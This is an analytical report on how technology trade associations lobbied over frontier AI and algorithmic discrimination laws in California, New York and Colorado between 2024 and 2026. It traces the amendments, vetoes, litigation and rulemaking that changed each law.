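Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices. These practices make it hard to argue that publishing general information is dangerous. The coalition had a stronger case against publishing specific defenses, and Wiener removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure. The associations then objected that hackers might steal the summaries of these assessments from the state's Office of Emergency Services.

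Opponents of audits mainly argued that nobody was ready to do them. The Business Software Alliance pointed out that auditors had no agreed standards for judging an AI developer's compliance and would need access to confidential information. Daylami also cited New York, whose legislature had just passed a frontier AI bill without audits. But the committee had set the start date at 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, and the working group had emphasized outside evaluation. Dropping the audits left California more dependent on developers' own reports and on whistleblowers. The law doesn't protect outside testers, because its protection for contractors was also removed.

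In September, the coalition complained of "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". The maximum fine was $1 million, and the amount depended on the severity of the violation. Wiener did not grant the 60-day right to cure, but he exempted misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

### Positions in September

In its September analysis, the committee listed Chamber of Progress as opposed, and CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet as opposed unless amended. NetChoice was not on the list. Staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared in print only late the previous week.

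Chamber of Progress may have had an older version of SB 53 in mind, but the joint letter from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet discusses the September 5 amendments. The three groups thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but still objected to the size threshold, the whistleblower rules and the lack of a right to cure. They also wanted the bill to say that a developer's duties did not extend to models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified.

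### The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before the California hearing. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It also counted a model as a frontier model if a developer had spent more than $5 million training it on a frontier model's outputs.

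These developers had to publish a safety and security protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by an unconventional weapon or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. This ban kept a part of SB 1047's approach that SB 53 had dropped. Only the attorney general could sue, for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

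The associations had opposed an earlier version of the RAISE Act. On May 12 Chamber of Progress, CCIA and NetChoice joined five other organizations and one individual in signing the R Street Institute's letter, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The signatories objected to annual audits, to fines based on a developer's computing costs and headcount, and to liability for misuse by third parties. They also asked why, if the models were so dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, the state's research computing project. The bill that passed no longer included the audits or the formula for fines.

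TechNet did not sign the letter and is not among the opponents named in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Transformer's October account of the industry's campaign. This does not show that TechNet was neutral, since an association can lobby without publishing a letter.

### The veto requests

On June 17, NetChoice and CCIA asked Hochul to veto the bill. Kyle Sepe of CCIA (2025) warned of "sweeping liability rules that punish developers for uses they can't predict or control". CCIA also claimed that the bill would ban standard safeguards and remove legal protections developers relied on, and that this would be especially harmful for openly shared models. The passed text contains no such ban, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

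Patrick Hedger of NetChoice made a similar complaint about liability, comparing AI developers to a carmaker blamed for a speeding driver. But under the bill, harm by another person counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and better design or safeguards could have prevented or reduced the harm. Hedger's objection to the bill's vagueness is stronger, because terms like "reasonable" and "appropriate" would have left much to the attorney general's judgment.

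Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale" and any demonstrated urgency. Bores replied in Transformer that AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 safety promises to the White House. Gounardes and Bores pointed out in a joint statement, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025), that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had voluntarily agreed to follow a European code of practice. That is good evidence that large developers could manage such duties, though a company may accept a voluntary code more readily than a law with $30 million fines.

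### NetChoice's First Amendment argument

NetChoice was also the group that raised a constitutional objection. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, argued as follows:

1. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, found that California compelled speech by requiring businesses to give opinions on the potential harms of their websites.
2. The RAISE Act requires developers to describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm".
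3. This is the same kind of compelled opinion.
4. The act therefore raises the same First Amendment problem.

The third step is the weakest. The California law in *Bonta* made businesses judge whether children might see harmful content, much of which was lawful speech, whereas the RAISE Act requires developers to describe their own testing and security procedures. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, and New York could defend much of the protocol requirement on that basis. Federal courts in New York also do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

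NetChoice could answer that the state should not be able to fine a company over whether a procedure "appropriately" reduces a danger nobody has yet seen, because that is a matter of opinion. A court might accept this for some parts of the protocol. But the bill as passed also regulated conduct through its safeguard and release rules, and its severability clause would have kept those rules in force if a court struck down the disclosures. Hochul's later changes removed both rules, so a successful speech challenge would now invalidate a larger share of the law.

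### How Hochul rewrote the act

A New York governor can sign or veto a bill like this one but cannot edit it. The threat of a veto, however, lets the governor bargain with the sponsors after the legislature has voted. If they agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature enacts the changes the next year in a second bill, known as a chapter amendment. This gives lobbyists another chance to change a bill they failed to stop, and the talks produce no public testimony or committee list of opponents.

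In her signing memorandum of December 2025, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the chapter amendment on March 27, 2026. The New York State Assembly's text of the amendment repeals the passed article and replaces it with a new one, much of it copied from SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, rather than 90 days after becoming law as in the original.

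| Provision | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million in training costs | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
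| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower section | No | No | Yes |
| Main state office | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions the amendment removed. Both were in earlier versions of the bill, but neither was in the version that passed.

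The switch to a revenue test matters for companies that spend heavily on training before they sell much. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup that the bill as passed would probably have covered. Under the amended act, such a company would avoid the main duties but would still have to report incidents and publish basic information about a frontier model. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet had criticized that test in California. New York also exempted Empire AI by name, despite the objection in the May letter.

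Associations and other opponents saw the release ban dropped and the fines cut by 90%. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The sponsors' allies still considered the result a win. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which had campaigned for the bill, called the signing "a rebuke to Big Tech's influence in the Trump White House".

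### The patchwork argument

Hedger's first objection to the RAISE Act was that it would add to a "patchwork", the associations' word for differing state rules that one company must follow. This was a prediction in June 2025, because no state yet had a law on frontier developers. New York later copied most of California's text, which removed many of the differences that the argument depended on.

Industry groups disagreed about whether this was enough. In June Tech:NYC (2025), a New York technology association separate from TechNet, warned that the RAISE Act and other bills would "squander" the state's lead in AI. In December it called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". The American Innovators Network, a startup lobby backed by Andreessen Horowitz, welcomed Hochul's amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* but complained that the act still added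 to "a growing patchwork".

Some real differences remain. Large developers in New York must file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years and help pay for the new office. They have 72 hours to report most incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The new office can also write further rules, so the two laws could diverge. Cooley's lawyers still thought companies could run one compliance program for both states. For a company with over $500 million in revenue, the extra cost of New York's law therefore looks modest.

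Matching state laws could not fully satisfy NetChoice, which had asked Hochul to encourage federal regulation instead. The Business Software Alliance also preferred a single national law, and many supporters of the state bills, including Anthropic and Bores, agreed in principle. These supporters disagreed with the associations about what states should do in the meantime. Bores told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists", and Wiener complained at the July hearing that Congress was doing "literally nothing".

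On December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). By March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws with a federal one.

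The California and New York laws already let the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. This partly addresses Boykin's point about national coordination, but state rules still govern the published safety frameworks.

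## Delaying and replacing Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's SB 24-205 dealt with discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person in education, jobs, loans, insurance, housing, health care, legal services or essential government services. Because coverage depended on use and the law had no compute threshold, it could apply to a modest scoring program but not to a frontier model that nobody used for such decisions. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, it was the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers.

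Suppose a Denver retailer buys software that scores job applicants. Under the 2024 law, the vendor would have been the developer and the retailer the deployer:

- The vendor would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from known or foreseeable discrimination. It would also have had to tell the retailer about the tool's training data, limitations and bias testing.
- The retailer would have had to run a risk management program, assess the tool's impact every year and after any major change, and tell applicants that it used the tool.
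- If the tool was a substantial factor in a rejection, the retailer would have owed the applicant the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.
- Each company would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general after learning that the tool had caused discrimination.

The associations argued that employment and civil rights laws already protected people like this applicant. Those laws do prohibit a biased rejection, whether a manager or a program makes it. But an applicant who never learns that a program scored her has little chance of proving bias, and the AI Act's notices and impact assessments addressed that problem.

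### The letter to Polis and the officials' own doubts

Polis set out his reservations about the bill in a signing statement. On May 24, 2024, sixteen organizations told him they shared his concerns in a letter published as AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024). TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress signed it, along with lenders, payment companies, advertisers and the Colorado Hospital Association. The letter lists earlier lobbying, including testimony that Kouri Marshall of Chamber of Progress gave to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April.

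The signers complained that the bill had passed the legislature in less than four weeks. Its sponsors had also tied its wording to a similar bill in Connecticut, so Colorado businesses had to follow amendments there to learn how their own state's bill might change. When Connecticut's bill failed, Colorado was the only state left with the rules. The signers asked for a task force and warned that a later start date would not by itself reduce the risk to businesses.

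In June, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, published an open letter promising to revise the law. They wanted to limit it to the riskiest systems and put the burden on developers instead of small companies that used their software. They also wanted the attorney general to investigate problems after they occurred, without routine reports from companies. They reinterpreted the right to appeal as a right to complain to the attorney general, and they were open to delaying the law.

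### What the associations told the task force

Rodriguez chaired the legislature's AI Impact Task Force. TechNet's *AI Impact Task Force Presentation* (2024), given on October 21, answered the June letter point by point. TechNet now called a delay "prudent". It also called the consumer's right to appeal "untenable in its current form" and wanted companies to have a right to cure violations.

TechNet was less enthusiastic about focusing the law on developers, many of which are its members. It replied that it still had questions about how the law applied, "though not in this exact approach". A retailer would rather have the software vendor do the testing, while the vendor wants to be responsible only for what it knows and controls. This conflict within industry recurred in every later negotiation.

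Marshall signed Chamber of Progress' *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), written comments to the task force. They are dated December 17, 2025, probably a mistake for 2024, because Marshall asked for a delay without mentioning the one the legislature passed in August 2025. He argued that the law regulated a technology when it should have targeted harm, and that its long list of exceptions showed how hard AI was to define. He also thought that stricter rules for software would create an opening for "offline discriminatory arbitrage", in which companies discriminate by older methods that attract less scrutiny. Discriminating by those methods would still have been illegal, so the argument is about how much paperwork each method requires. Marshall wanted rules for particular industries instead, and urged the task force to reject requests from consumer and labor groups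 to widen the law.

Mark Champoux made the most detailed requests on December 20, 2024, when he spoke to the task force on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. His slides, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), began with the June letter. Two of his main proposals, replacing the appeal with complaints to the attorney general and ending routine reports, closely followed that letter. The three officials had therefore already endorsed these ideas, although TechNet had asked for the appeal's removal even earlier.

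*Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), a 17-page draft by the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, gives a reason for each change. The groups thought it might be "legally problematic" to make a company report its own discrimination. Such an admission could expose the company to private lawsuits, though other laws already require companies to report data breaches and dangerous products. The groups also thought consumer complaints would help the attorney general spot patterns across companies. They may be right, but a complaint would not get a company to reconsider an applicant it had rejected.

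### SB 25-318 and the August special session

Rodriguez's SB 25-318 was meant to make the promised revision in the 2025 session, but it failed because negotiators could not agree on amendments before the session ended. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, told a Senate committee on May 5 that the bill was inadequate and that legislators should delay the 2024 law by a year if they could not fix it in time. He suggested requiring deployers only to disclose their use of AI, leaving any impact assessments to developers, and exempting startups. He also said his office would struggle to police so many deployers. Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the 2024 law, then blocked a last-minute delay with a filibuster, according to Simon.

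Polis called a special session for August, mainly about the budget, and put the AI law on its agenda. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) points out that Polis had also supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Four bills competed to change or replace the law. Industry backed HB 25B-1008, which would have replaced most of it with limited disclosures, while consumer advocates backed Rodriguez's SB 25B-004, the AI Sunshine Act.

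1. On Friday, August 22, a House committee cut HB 25B-1008 down to a delay until October 2026. One of its sponsors, Representative Michael Carter, said Aurora's schools expected to spend $1.5 million complying with the 2024 law, as Wilson, in *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law*, reported. Titone proposed May 2026 instead, fearing that industry would stop negotiating if it had too much time.
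2. By Sunday night, leading Democrats thought they had a deal on SB 25B-004. Rodriguez had dropped a requirement to give rejected people a list of the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the decision.
3. The deal collapsed on Monday over joint and several liability, under which a person could collect all of the damages from either the developer or the deployer. Rodriguez had removed protections that would have shielded companies in some circumstances. He withdrew the liability provision, but too late to save the agreement.
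4. Rodriguez replaced the whole bill with a new start date for the 2024 law, June 30, 2026.

Rodriguez blamed "big tech" for the collapse and said business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together. Oduro, of the research institute Data & Society, saw the delay as a win for industry because it gave companies another session to weaken the law. Simon called the delay a sign of the law's resilience, since its substance had survived lobbying by more than 100 organizations and the new date was close to the one its supporters had offered. Oduro's reading has held up better, because the legislature repealed the law nine months later.

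### The xAI lawsuit

The replacement began with a March 2026 draft bill, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). Its label, "Version: KILO", suggests that there were ten earlier versions. The text does not show which interest groups secured which clauses.

In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court, claiming that the 2024 law violated several parts of the US Constitution, as HR Dive (2026) reported. The US Justice Department joined the suit later that month. It argued that the law denied people equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, meaning harm to one group from a seemingly neutral rule. It also objected to the law's exemption for some discrimination intended to increase diversity. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge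 to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI regulation.

The legislature acted before the court decided these questions. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked for a pause, partly because legislators might replace the law, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it. His order protected companies from penalties for anything they did until 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. xAI would have 28 days after the state adopted new rules or a new law to seek that injunction or amend its complaint.

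The work group had published its draft before the suit, so the suit did not start the rewrite, but it probably weakened the position of the law's supporters. Until April, companies that rejected a compromise faced the full 2024 law on June 30. After the order, they could expect to avoid penalties for longer, and the state had to consider the cost of fighting the federal government.

### How SB 26-189 passed

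Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, with Representatives Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon as lead sponsors in the House. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14. The legislature passed the replacement in less than two weeks, although the associations had complained that four weeks was too short for the original.

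All three lead sponsors of the 2024 law, Rodriguez, Titone and Representative Manny Rutinel, backed its repeal. Their support suggests a compromise, but they reached it when the alternative was a law that might never take effect.

The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. In the hiring example, the vendor must tell the retailer about the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. The retailer must post a notice that it uses the tool. It must also send a rejected applicant a plain description of the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a person review the decision. The act does not require either company to test the tool for bias.

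### The December proposals and the new law

The table compares the 2024 law and the December 2024 proposals with the signed text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Provision | 2024 law | December 2024 proposal | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of discrimination | "Unlawful differential treatment or impact" against a protected group | A violation of existing anti-discrimination law | No definition of its own; relies on existing law |
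| Right to cure | None | 90 days | 60 days, until 2030, with exceptions |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | Only on request, with reasonable cause to suspect a violation | No duty to self-report; companies keep records for three years |
| Appeal or human review | Appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Complaint to the attorney general instead | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
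| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | Yes, but complying with the statute is enough | No |
| Deployers' impact assessments | Every year and after major changes | No more than once a year | None |
| Lenders | Covered, with an exemption for some banks | Exempt if federal credit discrimination law covers them | Covered, but one notice can satisfy both state and federal law |
| Start date | February 1, 2026 | February 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

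Industry got most of what it wanted on enforcement. A company can usually fix a violation before the attorney general sues, unless the violation was knowing or repeated or he decides that it can't be cured. Companies no longer have to report themselves. Developers must disclose known risks but not foreseeable ones, as the three groups had requested. For 2026–27, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the act, which pays for less than half of a full-time job.

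The biggest gains went beyond the December proposals. The three groups had accepted a duty of care and annual impact assessments, and the new law has neither. In this it resembles HB 25B-1008, the bill industry backed in August 2025, which combined disclosure with liability under existing anti-discrimination law. Hospitals and other health care providers in Colorado are also exempt from most of the act, except when they make decisions about employment or financial assistance. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as complying with the act, except in their own hiring.

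Industry won only a qualification on appeals. Rejected applicants can still ask for human review, by a trained reviewer who must consider the relevant evidence, have authority to overturn the decision and not simply default to the tool's output. The 2024 law did not say what human review involved. But the new law limits review to what is "commercially reasonable", which is a looser limit than the earlier "technically feasible". A large employer that rejects thousands of applicants a week might be able to have people reconsider them all, but still argue that the cost was unreasonable.

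The liability terms were mixed. If the applicant sues for discrimination under existing law, a court divides liability between the vendor and the retailer according to fault. The vendor is liable only if the retailer used the tool as the vendor intended, marketed or agreed. The act does not create the joint and several liability that ended the deal in August 2025. But the law generally voids contract clauses that would make the retailer pay for the vendor's own discrimination, which protects small deployers with little bargaining power.

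The new law has no exemption for small companies. Champoux had listed one as a question for further review, and Weiser had wanted one for startups. The law protects trade secrets but not the wider category of "confidential or proprietary" information in the December draft. Industry also failed to limit the attorney general's power to write rules. The three groups had wanted to stop him from adding requirements, but the legislature ordered him to write rules on notices and human review.

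### The rules and the hearing of October 26

Weiser's office published draft rules on August 11, 2026. According to Byte Back, the rules apply the act to companies between the original developer and the deployer. They also explain when a tool "materially influences" a decision. The office offered two possible tests and asked for comments, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*. It released a revised draft on October 6 and held a public hearing on October 26.

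Technology, banking and other business groups wanted more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the rules apply no sooner than 12 months after publication. Weiser's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that such a promise would not bind future enforcement and did not define those terms. The right to cure also gives companies some protection, but it does not help them plan a compliance system before they see the final rules.

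Crenshaw also objected to the October draft's test for whether a tool had influenced a decision. The draft would presume influence if the tool's output concerned the applicant, the manager reviewed it and the decision matched it. Crenshaw thought this confused correlation with causation, because the manager might have reached the same decision independently. But the draft would let the employer rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, and the employer is much better placed than the applicant to know how the manager decided.

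He argued less convincingly that companies should disclose only categories of data sources, such as public records, and not name each source. The statute requires them to disclose "the types, categories, and sources of personal data used", which lists sources separately from categories. His practical objection is stronger, because a retailer may not know where its vendor's data broker got the information.

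Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, filed joint comments that called the draft a positive step but objected to provisions that deployers could use to evade their duties. EPIC's Kara Williams testified at the hearing that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

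*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reported that, as of November 20, the law was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027, for companies of every size and for nonprofits. The attorney general has until the same day to adopt the required rules, so companies may have little or no time to read the final rules before they have to follow them.
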